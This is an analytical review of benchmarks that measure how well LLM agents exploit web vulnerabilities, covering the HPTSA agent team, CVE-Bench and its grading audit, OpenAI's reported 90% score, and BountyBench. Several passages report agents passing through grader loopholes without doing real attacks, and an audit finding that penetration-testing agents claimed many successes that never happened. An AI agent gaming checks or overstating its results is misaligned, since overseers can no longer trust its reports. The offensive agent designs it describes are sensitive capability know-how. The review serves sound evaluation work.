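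In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models six levels of context, starting with the bare CVE description. Adding structured data from the US vulnerability database raised scores substantially, but extra advisories and related material from GitHub raised them less. A language model scored the exploits by comparing them with reference versions, and nobody ran them. The scores also included points for qualities such as documentation and safety, so the smaller gains from extra material may not reflect how often the exploits work. Two agent benchmarks from 2025, BountyBench and CyberGym, also vary how much information they provide, but they run what the agents produce.

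The gap between scores with and without the descriptions also depends on the agent. GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models exploited nothing in the 2024 test even with the descriptions, so removing the descriptions couldn't have lowered their scores. A very strong agent might also show almost no gap, because it would find the flaws anyway. A small gap can therefore be reassuring or alarming, depending on whether both scores are low or high.

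Information unrelated to the flaw can matter as much as the description. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 80 web vulnerabilities. The agents were given the description and source code for each and had to set up the application, locate the flaw and exploit it. The best success rate was 13.8% on a single attempt and 22.5% within three. These scores were low partly because the software was hard to get running, which no agent managed for even 40% of the flaws.

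In a separate test on 12 SQL injection flaws, Liu and colleagues varied only the help that agents had with logging in. The best agent triggered eight flaws (67%) when it had a login token, six when it had to log in by itself, and one when it had no login information. That drop is nearly as steep as the one in the 2024 experiment, even though the researchers removed no information about the vulnerabilities. A zero-day prompt that includes a username and password, as some in CVE-Bench do, may therefore give the agent more help than a vague CVE description would.

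## A team of GPT-4 agents on fourteen web vulnerabilities

Fang and colleagues also noticed that once their single agent had started on one type of attack, it struggled to go back and try another. All four then worked on a follow-up, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, in which one agent plans and others attack. The paper first appeared in June 2024, and a revision with different scores followed in March 2025. Zhu and colleagues published the final version in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

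In the final version, the team exploited 42% of 14 web vulnerabilities within five attempts without descriptions of the flaws, and 18% of its individual attempts succeeded. This was a clear improvement on the single agent, but 42% of 14 is only six vulnerabilities, and the researchers gave the team several kinds of help that an attacker might not have.

### How the team works

Zhu and colleagues call their system HPTSA (hierarchical planning and task-specific agents). A planner explores the website and decides which pages and types of flaw look promising. It sends instructions to a manager, which picks a specialist agent to carry them out. The manager also reads the results of earlier runs, so it can rerun the same specialist with more detailed instructions or try another.

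Four of the six specialists each handle one type of attack: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, cross-site request forgery, or server-side template injection, in which a server runs a visitor's input as part of a page template. The fifth operates the ZAP scanner, and the sixth is a general web attacker for everything else. Each specialist has a browser, a terminal and file tools, and the SQL injection agent also has sqlmap, a program that automates tests for that flaw. The researchers also gave the specialists documents about their subjects.

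In this arrangement, a specialist can concentrate on one type of flaw while the agents above it decide when to change approach. Page code made up most of the text that GPT-4 had to process, so to save money the researchers removed images, styling and other irrelevant code from web pages before passing them to the agents.

### Choosing and grading the targets

The researchers included only flaws published after the model's knowledge cutoff. They used a version of GPT-4 Turbo with a cutoff of 1 December 2023, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo Preview* page, and the flaws became public between 1 February and 24 May 2024. They also say they manually ensured that the agents didn't look up the flaws with search engines, which addresses Rohlf's main objection to the earlier experiment.

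Each flaw had to be in a web application and have a specific trigger, so that it would be clear whether an attack had worked. This rule excluded flaws in Python packages, some of which had been in the earlier test. It probably also made the benchmark easier, because an effect that is obvious to a grader is often obvious to the agent. The researchers also had to be able to exploit each flaw themselves, which ruled out software whose vulnerable version is no longer available.

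The 14 flaws are all in open-source software. Four are cross-site scripting, three are SQL injection and two are cross-site request forgery. The other five include an authorisation failure, a privilege escalation and a leak of customers' invoices. Seven are rated medium severity, three high and four critical. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the test to open-source web software may have produced a biased sample.

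The researchers graded the transcripts by hand and required evidence that the agent had both identified and exploited the vulnerability. Relying on agents' own reports would have been much less accurate. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) examined 360 runs of AI systems for penetration testing. The systems reported 132 successes, but a manual audit confirmed only 69. In some of the other 63, the system had guessed the answer or misunderstood the goal.

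Outsiders can't check the grading in the 2024 experiment. The paper describes only one transcript in detail and doesn't report how many people read each transcript or how often they disagreed. As in the earlier experiment, the researchers withheld their code and prompts at OpenAI's request.

The most informative comparison was between the team and the single agent from the earlier experiment, which the researchers ran both with and without help. They also tested MetaGPT, a general-purpose multi-agent system, and the scanners ZAP and Metasploit. None of these three exploited any of the vulnerabilities. MetaGPT's failure suggests that having several agents isn't enough.

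The single agent with help did best, at 1.8 times the team's pass@5. But it received the addresses of the vulnerable pages as well as the description of each flaw, and the addresses may have helped a great deal. The researchers discuss two flaws that the team never exploited. One was at an address that the website didn't mention anywhere, and the other was on a page that was hard to find and had no visible input fields. An agent that has the addresses doesn't need to search for such pages, so the 1.8-fold gap overstates the value of a catalogue description alone.

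### What the percentages amount to

The paper gives percentages and ratios instead of counts, but the benchmark is small enough to infer the counts from them. The inferred counts in the table assume five attempts at each of the 14 targets, or 70 attempts per system. The published 42% and 18% match 6 of 14 targets (42.9%) and 13 of 70 attempts (18.6%) if the researchers dropped the decimals instead of rounding.

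| System | Successful attempts (of 70) | Targets exploited (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 13 | 6 |
| Team with a general agent instead of specialists | 6 | 3 |
| Specialists called at random, with no hierarchy | 1 | 1 |
| Single agent without a description | 3 | 3 |

By the same reasoning, the single agent with the description and page addresses exploited 11 targets.

The abstract claims an improvement over earlier agents of "up to 4.3×". This is the ratio of the pass@1 scores, based on 13 successful attempts for the team and three for the single agent. On pass@5, the paper's primary metric, the team scored only 2.0 times as high. The ratios differ because the team's 13 successes covered six targets, while the single agent's three were each on a different target.

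Both ratios also depend heavily on the single agent's very few successes. One more success, on a new target, would have lowered the ratios to about 3.3 and 1.5.

Many of the team's successes were repeat exploits of the same targets. If all the targets had been equally hard, a pass@1 of 18% would have given a pass@5 of 1 − 0.82^5, or 63% (almost nine targets). But the team succeeded in 13 of its 30 attempts on six targets and in none of its 40 attempts on the other eight. Some of this shortfall could be luck, but the two hidden pages suggest that certain targets were nearly impossible for the team, so more attempts of the same kind wouldn't have helped much with those. Zhu and colleagues suggest making the specialists explore pages that are hard to reach. A real attacker could also search the software's open-source code for such pages.

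The paper's estimate of $24.40 per success ($4.39 per attempt divided by the success rate of 0.18) includes repeat successes on the same target. All 70 attempts would have cost about $307, or $51 for each of the six targets that the team exploited at least once. An attacker who stopped after the first success on each target would pay somewhat less.

The researchers compare their $24.40 estimate with $75 for a human expert, based on an hour and a half of work at $50 an hour. No expert attempted the 14 targets, so the $75 figure assumes a person would always succeed in that time. The comparison also leaves out the researchers' work collecting documents and adapting the prompts. They do say their estimates aren't meant to cover the full cost of a real attack.

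The researchers removed parts of the team to see which mattered. Replacing the specialists with a general agent halved the number of targets exploited, and calling specialists at random left only one success. Without the documents, the number of successful attempts fell from about 13 to six. The paper says pass@5 fell by 20% without the documents, but neither a 20% relative fall nor a 20-point fall gives a whole number of targets out of 14. The first version of the paper gives the same 20%, although its other scores were different, so the figure may be left over from that version.

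### Why did the scores fall between versions?

In the first version of their paper, Zhu and colleagues reported much better results, with a pass@1 of 33.3% and a pass@5 of 53%. They described a benchmark of 15 vulnerabilities, but their tables list only 14. The scores fit 15 targets, since 25 of 75 attempts is 33.3% and eight of 15 targets is 53%. No whole number out of 14 gives 53%. One target apparently counted towards the results but was missing from the tables.

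In the revision by Zhu and colleagues, the text and tables agree on 14 targets, and the scores are 18% and 42%. Twelve of the targets are unchanged. The researchers swapped one SQL injection flaw for another and replaced a flaw that let attackers run arbitrary code with a privilege escalation flaw. Both new flaws are rated critical, while the old ones were rated high and medium. However, a severity rating reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do, so it is a poor guide to how hard the flaw is to find.

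The researchers also gave the SQL injection agent sqlmap. They had left it out of the first version because its tests didn't work within a ten-minute limit in OpenAI's software. Pass@1 fell by almost half, although an extra tool should have improved the scores if it had any effect.

The reconstructed counts fall from 25 successful attempts to 13, and from eight exploited targets to six. The change of targets could explain this on its own, but it would be quite a coincidence. If the team did exactly as well as before on the 12 targets that the versions share, it must have exploited all three of the dropped targets, in at least 13 of 15 attempts, and only one of the two replacements, in at most three attempts.

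The researchers may also have changed the prompts or graded more strictly, or the agents may have been luckier the first time. The paper doesn't explain the fall or give results for each target, so readers can't separate the causes.

The first version is also inconsistent. Its cost section uses a success rate of 18% to calculate a cost of $24.39 per exploit, but the 33.3% reported elsewhere would give about $13. The 18% therefore predates the revision. The average cost of $4.39 also stayed the same when the targets and tools changed, which suggests that the researchers didn't recalculate it. The later scores are safer to cite because the later version at least lists every target it counts.

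### Nine tries in one attempt

One attempt by the team can include many attacks. In the transcript that Zhu and colleagues describe, the team sent its cross-site scripting, SQL injection and cross-site request forgery specialists to the same website three times each. Three of these nine runs exploited a flaw. The runs weren't independent, because the agents in charge used what they learned from earlier runs to direct later ones. For example, after the SQL injection specialist's failures, they told the next specialist to focus on the administration page.

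If other attempts were similar, five attempts at a target involved about 45 specialist runs. The single agent had no specialists to send back, so the two systems didn't get the same number of tries at the same k. The team's score is still valid, since a real attacker could use the same system and benefit from the same retries, but the 18% is the chance of success over a whole series of attacks rather than in a single attack.

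It is not clear how much of the team's advantage came from the extra tries. They seem to have been cheap, since an attempt by the team cost only about 25% more than the $3.52 per attempt for the single agent in the earlier experiment. But that experiment used different targets, and the paper doesn't give the single agent's costs on the new ones. The team that called specialists at random succeeded only once, which suggests that extra tries aren't enough without good planning, provided that this team made about as many tries as the full team. The paper doesn't confirm that it did. Giving every system the same budget for each target would have made the comparison fairer.

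On its second run, the cross-site scripting specialist exploited a flaw other than the catalogued one. This made no difference to the result, because it exploited the intended flaw on its third run. But the researchers don't explain in the paper how they graded attempts that exploited only an unlisted flaw, so it is unclear whether the 42% includes any.

The paper, which mentions the unlisted flaw only in parentheses, also doesn't report whether anyone already knew about it. If nobody did, it was the only vulnerability the paper describes that was a zero-day in the usual security sense.

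Two of the benchmark's 14 flaws are in the same content management system, and the team exploited both in this one attempt. The paper doesn't report whether the attempt counted towards one task or both. If it counted towards both, the two tasks weren't really separate tests, and it isn't quite right to treat the results as 70 separate attempts. Counting one attempt twice could make a noticeable difference because the team exploited only six targets in total.

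In their later CVE-Bench paper, Zhu and colleagues criticise their group's earlier tests for including few vulnerabilities and evaluating only one type of attack on each.

### Help from the researchers

The researchers customised the prompts for each flaw and gave the agents any user account that the attack required. In the published transcript, the specialists log in with the credentials provided and reach the administration page. How much this helps depends on the site. If anyone can register, an account gives an attacker little advantage, but an account with access to the administration page could save most of the work. Help with logging in made a large difference in Liu and colleagues' test on SQL injection flaws.

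Because the prompts are secret, nobody outside the project can check whether they revealed anything else, such as the type of flaw. The transcript is some evidence that they didn't reveal the type. The team started with generic instructions and tried three types of attack, which would have been strange if the prompt had named the right one.

The choice of specialists is another form of help. The team has a dedicated specialist for the type of flaw in nine of the 14 vulnerabilities, including all three successes that the paper discusses. These types are common in web software, so an attacker might well have built the same specialists. But the paper doesn't mention a separate set of vulnerabilities for developing the team, so the researchers may have designed it with the test targets in mind. If so, it would probably do worse on new targets with a different mix of flaws. CVE-Bench gives some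 evidence on this, since the group reused the design there on 40 other vulnerabilities.

The documents given to the agents raise the same concern, though they appear to have been general guides rather than write-ups of the flaws in the test. Zhu and colleagues say that they searched the web for documents relevant to "the specific vulnerability at hand", but the appendix lists guides that any attacker could read, such as an introduction to cross-site scripting and a book on SQL injection. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of documents. The main text gives five or six per agent, but the appendix lists four for each of the three main specialists, two for the template injection agent, one for the general agent and none for the ZAP agent.

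### Other models in the same team

The researchers also ran the team with two open models, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and neither exploited any target. Llama refused 31% of the time, which would be about 22 of 70 attempts. These refusals counted as failures, so its score reflects its safeguards as well as its hacking skills.

Refusals hardly matter in Llama's case, because it also failed every time it didn't refuse. The researchers report that the open models often repeated the same mistaken approach. But refusals could distort the score of a more capable model. If a model refused 31% of attempts and succeeded in 18% of all attempts, its success rate when it tried would be 26%. The 26% rate better measures what the model can do, while the 18% rate is more relevant to someone using it with its safeguards in place. The paper doesn't give GPT-4's refusal rate but implies it was lower than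 the open models'.

The final version of the paper adds a test with o3, a later OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. With o3, the team scored 16% on pass@1 (11 successful attempts) and 36% on pass@5 (five targets), slightly worse than with GPT-4. The difference is two attempts and one target, which is far too small to show that either model is better. One target out of 14 is 7.1 percentage points, but the appendix gives the pass@5 gap as 8.6% in one paragraph and 6% in the next.

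Zhu and colleagues blame the documents for o3's performance. In 30% of its attempts, o3 copied commands from them without adapting them to the website, and often got an error because the page didn't exist. This suggests that help designed for one model can hold another back. The paper doesn't report a test of o3 without the documents, so it can't show how well o3 would do in a scaffold that suited it. Refusals weren't a major factor. After the researchers reworded the start of the prompt, o3 refused only 2.9% of the time, or in about two attempts.

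The o3 test also breaks the researchers' rule about dates. OpenAI's *o3* page gives a knowledge cutoff of 1 June 2024, eight days after the last of the 14 flaws became public. The training data could therefore include information about any of them, though this is less likely for those published in late May. The paper doesn't mention this possibility. Contamination would normally raise a score, so it doesn't explain why o3 failed to beat GPT-4. But because contamination is possible, o3's 36% isn't a reliable zero-day result, even if the prompts contained no descriptions of the flaws.

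### How others cite the results

New Atlas soon reported the first version's 53% figure under the headline *GPT-4 autonomously hacks zero-day security flaws with 53% success rate*, which leaves out the five attempts. The article also describes the flaws as previously unknown, although all of the listed ones were in the public catalogue.

Researchers have made similar mistakes. In *AutoPentest*, Henke (2025) correctly explains that the experimenters ran each test five times and checked whether at least one run succeeded, but then calls the resulting 53% the team's "overall success rate". The original paper uses that term for pass@1, which was 33.3%. The revision had already reduced pass@1 to 18% when Henke's paper appeared in May 2025.

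Henke also says that the agents' prompts included the official description of each vulnerability, and questions the zero-day claim on that basis. In the original experiment, only the single agent used as an upper bound received the descriptions. The mistake is understandable, since the team's prompts were customised and secret, but it misrepresents a zero-day test as a one-day test. *xOffense*, from September 2025, accurately reports the result as 42% pass@5 and 18% pass@1 for GPT-4 on 14 vulnerabilities.

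## CVE-Bench: forty critical web vulnerabilities and an audit of their grading

The agent team's 2024 test had 14 targets, and the researchers graded it by reading transcripts. In March 2025, the same group released CVE-Bench, which has 40 vulnerabilities and grades attacks with a program. Zhu and colleagues reported that agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o could exploit up to 13% of them. Eleven months later, OpenAI reported 90% for one of its newer models. In between, the benchmark's builders discovered that their graders could credit agents with attacks that never happened. They released a corrected version, but OpenAI's score comes from version 1.0.

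### Forty flaws and eight ways to succeed

All 40 flaws are rated critical, which means they score at least 9.0 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. Eleven are in the website-building program WordPress or its plugins, and seven are in AI applications. Three of the flaws are in the same AI application, and two other programs have two each.

An agent succeeds if it produces any one of eight effects. It can make the site unresponsive, read files on the server, create a file there, change the database, read a secret table, log in as the administrator, raise the privileges of an ordinary account, or make the server send a request to a forbidden address. For each flaw, the builders wrote a reference exploit that produces one of these effects, but the agent can succeed with a different one. Nine of the reference exploits read the database, nine create a file, and only one logs in as the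 administrator.

The grader runs alongside the application and checks for traces of each effect. On a WordPress site, for example, it compares a database table's checksum (a short fingerprint of its contents) with an earlier one. A different checksum shows that the table changed, but not who changed it or whether they were allowed to. Anyone can rerun these checks, which was impossible with the hand grading used in 2024.

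Zhu and colleagues published the graders but only one of the reference exploits, withholding the rest to prevent contamination. This protection is limited because they based their exploits on public ones where those existed.

CVE-Bench tested three scaffolds, all with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. One came from Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, and another was the team of agents from the 2024 experiment, with sqlmap added. The third was AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that plans its steps and criticises its own work. Each scaffold made five attempts at each of the 40 flaws in both the zero-day and one-day settings, for a total of 200 attempts per setting. An average attempt cost between $0.60 and $1.70.

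The scaffolds didn't get the same feedback. AutoGPT was instructed to continue until a status page on the grading server showed that it had succeeded, while the Cybench agent had to judge for itself whether its exploit had worked and could declare success only once. AutoGPT was therefore less likely to stop early because it wrongly believed it had finished, which makes it harder to attribute its results to its planning and self-criticism.

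### Which setting does the 13% belong to?

The paper is inconsistent about its main result. The abstract and Zhu and colleagues' slides for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, both give "up to 13%" without mentioning the setting or the number of attempts. The introduction gives 13% for the agent team with five attempts in the one-day setting. The results section gives 13% for the zero-day setting and 25% for the one-day setting, as did the copy Zhu and colleagues posted in April 2025.

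*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the best scores from the conference version in a history of results on the benchmark. A summary of a talk by Kang, the project's senior researcher, gives a zero-day success rate of 10%.

| Where the score appears | Zero-day | One-day |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction of the paper | Not given | 13% (pass@5) |
| Results section of the paper | 13% | 25% |
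| Fan and colleagues | 8.0% (pass@1), 10.0% (pass@5) | 7.0% (pass@1), 12.5% (pass@5) |
| Summary of Kang's talk | 10% | Not given |

The results section gives its two figures without the number of attempts. They are the highest in a chart that shows both one and five attempts, so they must be pass@5 scores. With five attempts at each of 40 tasks, pass@5 can only be a multiple of 2.5%, so 13% must be 12.5% rounded up, or five flaws. Likewise, 10% is four flaws and 25% is ten.

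The introduction, Fan and colleagues' list and Kang's talk are consistent and suggest that the best agent exploited four flaws without descriptions and five with them. The 25% figure appears only in the paper's results section, chart caption and conclusion, so it is probably wrong. A summary of another talk by Kang gives a range of 10–15%, which also excludes 25%.

The choice matters more for the comparison between settings than for the headline result. Descriptions doubled the number of flaws that the best agent exploited, from five to ten, if the results section is right, but added only one if the other sources are right. The best pass@1 score was slightly higher without descriptions (16 successes in 200 attempts, compared with 14), although the two scores may come from different agents.

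### Easier flaws than the listed one

AutoGPT was the scaffold that did better on pass@5 without the descriptions, because it found easier flaws than the listed ones. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a payroll system, where the listed vulnerability is an SQL injection flaw on a page inside the application and the reference exploit uses it to read the database. AutoGPT instead found an SQL injection flaw in the login form and used it to log in as the administrator. Both the flaw and the effect differed from the intended ones, but the attempt counted because logging in as the administrator is one of the eight permitted effects.

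The paper presents this as an example of success without a description, but the detailed account of the case places it in the one-day setting. If that account is right, AutoGPT had the description and still got in through a different flaw, so the one-day scores would also count exploits of unlisted flaws.

An agent could do worse with more information because the two prompts set different tasks. With the zero-day prompt, the agent can look for any vulnerability that will produce one of the eight effects, whereas with the one-day prompt it has to exploit the particular vulnerability described. Suppose the invented hotel booking system has its listed flaw in the guest search and an easier one in the login form. An agent that reads the description might spend all 30 rounds on the guest search and succeed 10% of the time. Without the description, it might try the login form first and succeed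 30% of the time.

A description of a vulnerability should make that vulnerability easier to exploit. But breaking into the application isn't necessarily harder without a description, because the agent is then free to look for the weakest point. The difference between scores with and without a description therefore doesn't cleanly measure how much the description helps.

The agents' habits also affect the score. Zhu and colleagues observed that agents often focused too much on the login form. This helps when the form is vulnerable, but otherwise it leaves fewer rounds for exploring the rest of the site.

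Later results suggest that descriptions usually help. Fan and colleagues ran a deliberately simple agent 16 times on every task in version 2.1 of the benchmark, using four open models. All four models did better with descriptions, scoring between 15.8% and 26.1% on pass@1, compared with 13.0% to 18.3% without. The Cybench agent running DeepSeek-V3.1 was an exception, scoring 15.0% without descriptions and 12.5% with them, but the difference is only one task.

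Extra attempts also helped much more with a description. Going from one attempt to 16 raised Kimi-K2.5's score from 26.1% to 37.5% with descriptions, but only from 18.3% to 20.0% without. The most extreme case was Qwen3-235B without descriptions, which scored 14.7% on pass@1 and 15.0% on pass@16, so it must have solved six of the 40 tasks almost every time and the rest never.

CVE-Bench's graders can't distinguish exploits of the listed flaw from exploits of other flaws. The builders could check by running each successful exploit against the patched version of the application, as Xiao and colleagues do for Firefox. An exploit that still works there must have used something other than the listed flaw. The builders could report totals with and without these exploits instead of rejecting them.

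### What the audit found

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, July 2025) presents a checklist for finding errors in tests of AI agents. The researchers applied it to ten widely used benchmarks and used CVE-Bench as a case study of how to correct the errors. Three of them had helped create CVE-Bench, so the group was partly auditing its own work.

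The checklist is based on two conditions. Task validity requires that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the test is supposed to measure. Outcome validity requires that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task.

In the hotel example, a database password left in a public file would break task validity, because an agent could steal the secret table without any hacking skill. The grader would still correctly report the theft. A grader that reported a theft whenever the agent uploaded any file would break outcome validity. A task that nobody can complete also breaks task validity, and a grader that misses a real theft also breaks outcome validity.

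Seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with task validity, and seven had problems with outcome validity. In the airline section of τ-bench, for instance, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the tasks. Those tasks are impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the grader only checks that the database is the same as before.

CVE-Bench's more serious error was in how it graded time-based SQL injection. In this attack, someone who can't see a query's results makes the database pause whenever a guess is correct, then infers the data from the delays. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log, but a logged command may never run, because another part of the query can make it unnecessary. An agent could therefore pass without extracting any data, which is a failure of outcome validity. Tools like sqlmap send pause commands as a routine test, so an agent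 might have passed just by running one.

The other main error was that the grader checked only whether a request had reached the forbidden address, not whether the agent had made the web application send it. Since the agent was on the same internal network, it could send the request itself. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang write in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that they became suspicious because a GPT-4o agent kept succeeding at a task that should have required it to build a malicious web server. They had an expert check every task before release, but an expert who confirms that the intended exploit works may not notice that a much simpler method also passes.

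A reader commented under their post that such shortcuts might be another form of intelligence. This is reasonable for the payroll system's login form, where the agent found a real weakness that an attacker could use. It is much less convincing for the forbidden address, because an agent that contacts a server directly hasn't compromised anything, and a real attacker would gain nothing from it.

It isn't always clear whether an agent has found a clever attack or a faulty task. The payroll system also had an administration page that anyone could open without logging in. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang classed this as a failure of task validity and closed the page in version 2.0. They don't explain whether the original software had the same weakness or whether they introduced it when rebuilding the system. If the original had it, they removed a real vulnerability for being too easy, although they had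 treated the flaw in the same application's login form as a legitimate discovery.

### How large was the overestimate?

According to the audit's abstract, the checklist reduced overestimation on CVE-Bench "by 33%". This means percentage points, as the introduction makes clear. The unrounded figure is 32.5 points, or 13 of the 40 tasks, and it comes entirely from the SQL injection error. In a separate comparison, correcting the error with the forbidden address lowered scores by up to another 10 points.

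The researchers seem to have corrected CVE-Bench's graders before measuring the scores in the paper. The published 13% can't have been 32.5 points too high, since that would make the true score negative, and the audit describes CVE-Bench as a benchmark that the researchers improved during development. Fan and colleagues also estimate the best one-day scores after the corrections at about 7.0% on pass@1 and 12.5% on pass@5, the same as the scores they list for the original paper.

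However, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang present the corrections as new in version 2.0. The researchers may have used corrected graders for the paper but first released them in version 2.0. That would reconcile the accounts, though neither document confirms it. Anyone who reported later results from the released version 1.0 may have used the faulty graders.

The size of the SQL injection error is also uncertain. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report that the correction affected nine of the 40 tasks, so regrading the same attempts could have lowered a score by at most 22.5 points, not 32.5. Similarly, the forbidden address correction changed three tasks, which can account for 7.5 points but not 10. If the researchers ran the agents again after each correction, chance could explain some of the difference, but they don't say whether they did.

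Fan and colleagues estimate that correcting the SQL injection grader had an even larger effect, reducing the best one-day pass@5 from about 57.5% to 12.5%. All of these figures show that false successes could greatly outnumber real ones.

Errors like these inflate pass@5 more than pass@1. If a grader wrongly passes 5% of attempts on tasks that the agent can't do, pass@1 on those tasks is 5%, but pass@5 is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Fan and colleagues estimate that the correction for the forbidden address lowered pass@1 from about 8% to 7% and pass@5 from about 22.5% to 12.5%.

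### Versions 2.0 and 2.1

In CVE-Bench 2.0, an agent that uses time-based SQL injection must extract data from a particular database column, and the forbidden server accepts requests only from the web application. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang also corrected two tasks in which the grader had counted failed logins as successful.

When the test starts, version 2.0 also generates new secrets for agents to steal. Previously, the secrets were written into the benchmark's public code, so a model could have seen them in training and repeated them without attacking anything.

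Version 2.0 also separates the three tasks that use the same AI application. All three flaws were in the same version of the software, so an agent that found one way in could use it on all three tasks and gain 7.5 points. Each task now blocks some of the routes that the others leave open. This makes the tasks more independent, but the tested software now differs slightly from what people installed.

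Version 2.1.0, which Steel.dev's benchmark registry dates to January 2026, changed what counts as success. According to Fan and colleagues, it replaced arbitrary file upload with remote code execution, which means making the server run the attacker's own commands. This is usually a higher standard, because an uploaded file may never run. Nine of the original reference exploits created a file, so the change could affect a substantial part of the benchmark.

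The corrected versions still had errors. Fan and colleagues found that the grader for WordPress tasks could record the state of the database before WordPress had finished setting it up. The grader could then attribute WordPress's own changes to the agent. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang had fixed timing problems of this kind in version 2.0, but evidently not all. Because 11 of the 40 tasks involve WordPress, this error could in principle raise a score by as much as 27.5 percentage points. Fan and colleagues corrected it before running their own tests.

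Graders can also miss real successes. Bulanek (2026), in *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap*, reports that the grader crashed on several targets and that the benchmark recorded the crashes as failed attacks. Bulanek runs a company whose agent received those failing grades, and an agent's own report of a serious finding is weak evidence that it broke in. But a grader crash isn't evidence that the attack failed, so those attempts should have no grade.

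Some people report CVE-Bench scores using modified versions of the builders' code. The UK AI Security Institute's *CVEBench* adapts an early copy of the original, which has since changed. One of the two ways of running the adaptation supports only some of the 40 flaws. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the version number and the list of tasks.

### From 13% to 90%

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) reports pass@1 scores of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 87% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, based on three attempts per task. OpenAI used the zero-day prompt and didn't give the models the applications' source code, so they had to probe the sites from outside.

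OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks, citing "infrastructure challenges" in adapting the benchmark to its own systems. It doesn't list the six missing tasks, but they can't have made much difference. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored about 77% if it had failed every attempt at all six, and about 92% if it had passed every attempt.

With three attempts at each of 34 tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex's 90% is about 92 successes out of 102 and GPT-5.2-Codex's 87% is about 89, a difference that could easily be luck. Yet OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to test whether a model can attack consistently, and it reports that GPT-5.2-Codex wasn't consistent enough for a "High" rating in cybersecurity, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber benchmarks. If CVE-Bench was the deciding test for consistency, about three attempts separated a pass from a fail. OpenAI describes the two models' performance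 as comparable and calls the High rating a precaution.

The table compares some of the zero-day results. Fan and colleagues' own system, CyberEvolver, diagnoses each failed attempt and rewrites its scaffold before trying again. Its score isn't a true pass@16, because later attempts build on earlier ones.

| Model and scaffold | Version | Zero-day score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best of three scaffolds | Original paper | 8.0% (pass@1), 10.0% (pass@5) |
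| Kimi-K2.5, simple agent | 2.1 | 18.3% (pass@1), 20.0% (pass@16) |
| Kimi-K2.5, agent team | 2.1 | 35.0% (pass@4) |
| Kimi-K2.5, CyberEvolver | 2.1 | 37.5% (up to 16 attempts) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's set-up | 1.0, 34 tasks | 90% (pass@1) |

Comparing 13% with 90% understates the improvement in one respect, because the 13% is the success rate with five attempts and the 90% is the rate with one. On pass@1, the increase is from about 8% to 90%.

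Better models account for part of this. The agent team gives the best evidence, because Fan and colleagues ran the same design that the CVE-Bench paper had tested with GPT-4o. With the four newer models, it exploited between 17.5% and 35.0% of the flaws in four zero-day attempts. With GPT-4o, it had exploited at most 13%, despite having five attempts and graders that were easier to fool.

The scaffold also has a large effect. Kimi-K2.5 scored 20% with the simple agent after 16 attempts, but 35% in the team after only four. OpenAI ran its models with its own tools and doesn't mention the original limit of 30 rounds in its card, so each attempt may have involved much more work.

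The benchmark version probably matters too. OpenAI used version 1.0, apparently the one with the faulty graders, and its card doesn't mention any corrections. The two main errors raised the scores of GPT-4o agents by up to 32.5 and 10 points. Subtracting both from 90% would leave about 47%, still far above the 2025 result. This is a rough calculation because a different model might exploit the errors more often or hardly at all, and nobody measured the effects of version 1.0's other errors.

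Contamination is another possibility, since all 40 flaws had been public for about 20 months when OpenAI published the card. The model could also have seen the secrets in the code of version 1.0. There is no direct evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex relied on any of this, but the 90% isn't a clean zero-day score, as the 2025 scores were meant to be. Fan and colleagues include it in their history of results but decline to compare it directly with version 2.1.

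Two more tests would separate most of these explanations. Running GPT-4o with OpenAI's tools on the same 34 tasks in version 1.0 would show how much the set-up contributes. Running GPT-5.3-Codex on a corrected version of the benchmark would show how much the graders contribute. Measuring contamination would require vulnerabilities published after the model's training ended.

OpenAI also reports that its security experts consider these vulnerabilities relatively straightforward. That makes the 90% result less surprising and suggests that the low scores of 2025 reflected the limits of GPT-4o and its scaffolds more than the difficulty of the vulnerabilities. In September 2026, seven months after OpenAI's card, Bulanek still gave roughly 13% as the best published result.

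## BountyBench and CyberGym: varying how much the agent is told

In 2024, Fang and colleagues compared only two settings, with a description of the flaw and without one. Real attackers often have partial information, such as a program's history of access problems or a crash report that a user posted. BountyBench and CyberGym, both from 2025, cover more of the range between the two settings by giving agents information in steps.

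*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) tested eight agents on 40 security flaws in 25 open-source systems. Each flaw had earned someone a bug bounty, a reward for reporting or fixing it. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) collected 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. On both benchmarks, agents did much better when they were told more. On BountyBench, the best agent without a hint succeeded on 12.5% of tasks, while the best agent with full bounty reports succeeded on 67.5%.

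### How BountyBench recognises a find

BountyBench has three tasks. In Detect, the agent gets the source code, a running copy of the software and any logins it needs, and has to find a flaw and exploit it. In Exploit, it gets a report on one flaw and has to exploit that flaw. In Patch, it has to repair a flaw without breaking the software.

Detect is the hardest task to grade because the agent can choose any flaw, so the builders don't know in advance what the attack will do. CVE-Bench handles this with its list of eight permitted effects. BountyBench uses patches instead.

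Suppose the invented hotel booking system has two known flaws: the SQL injection in the guest search, and a missing permission check that lets one hotel cancel another's bookings. The builders make one copy of the system with only the search fixed and another with only the permission check fixed. The agent submits a script that attacks the system and reports whether the attack worked. If the script works on the original but fails on the copy where the permission check is fixed, the agent must have exploited the missing check. The agent is never told which flaws are known, and grading doesn't require a description of a successful attack.

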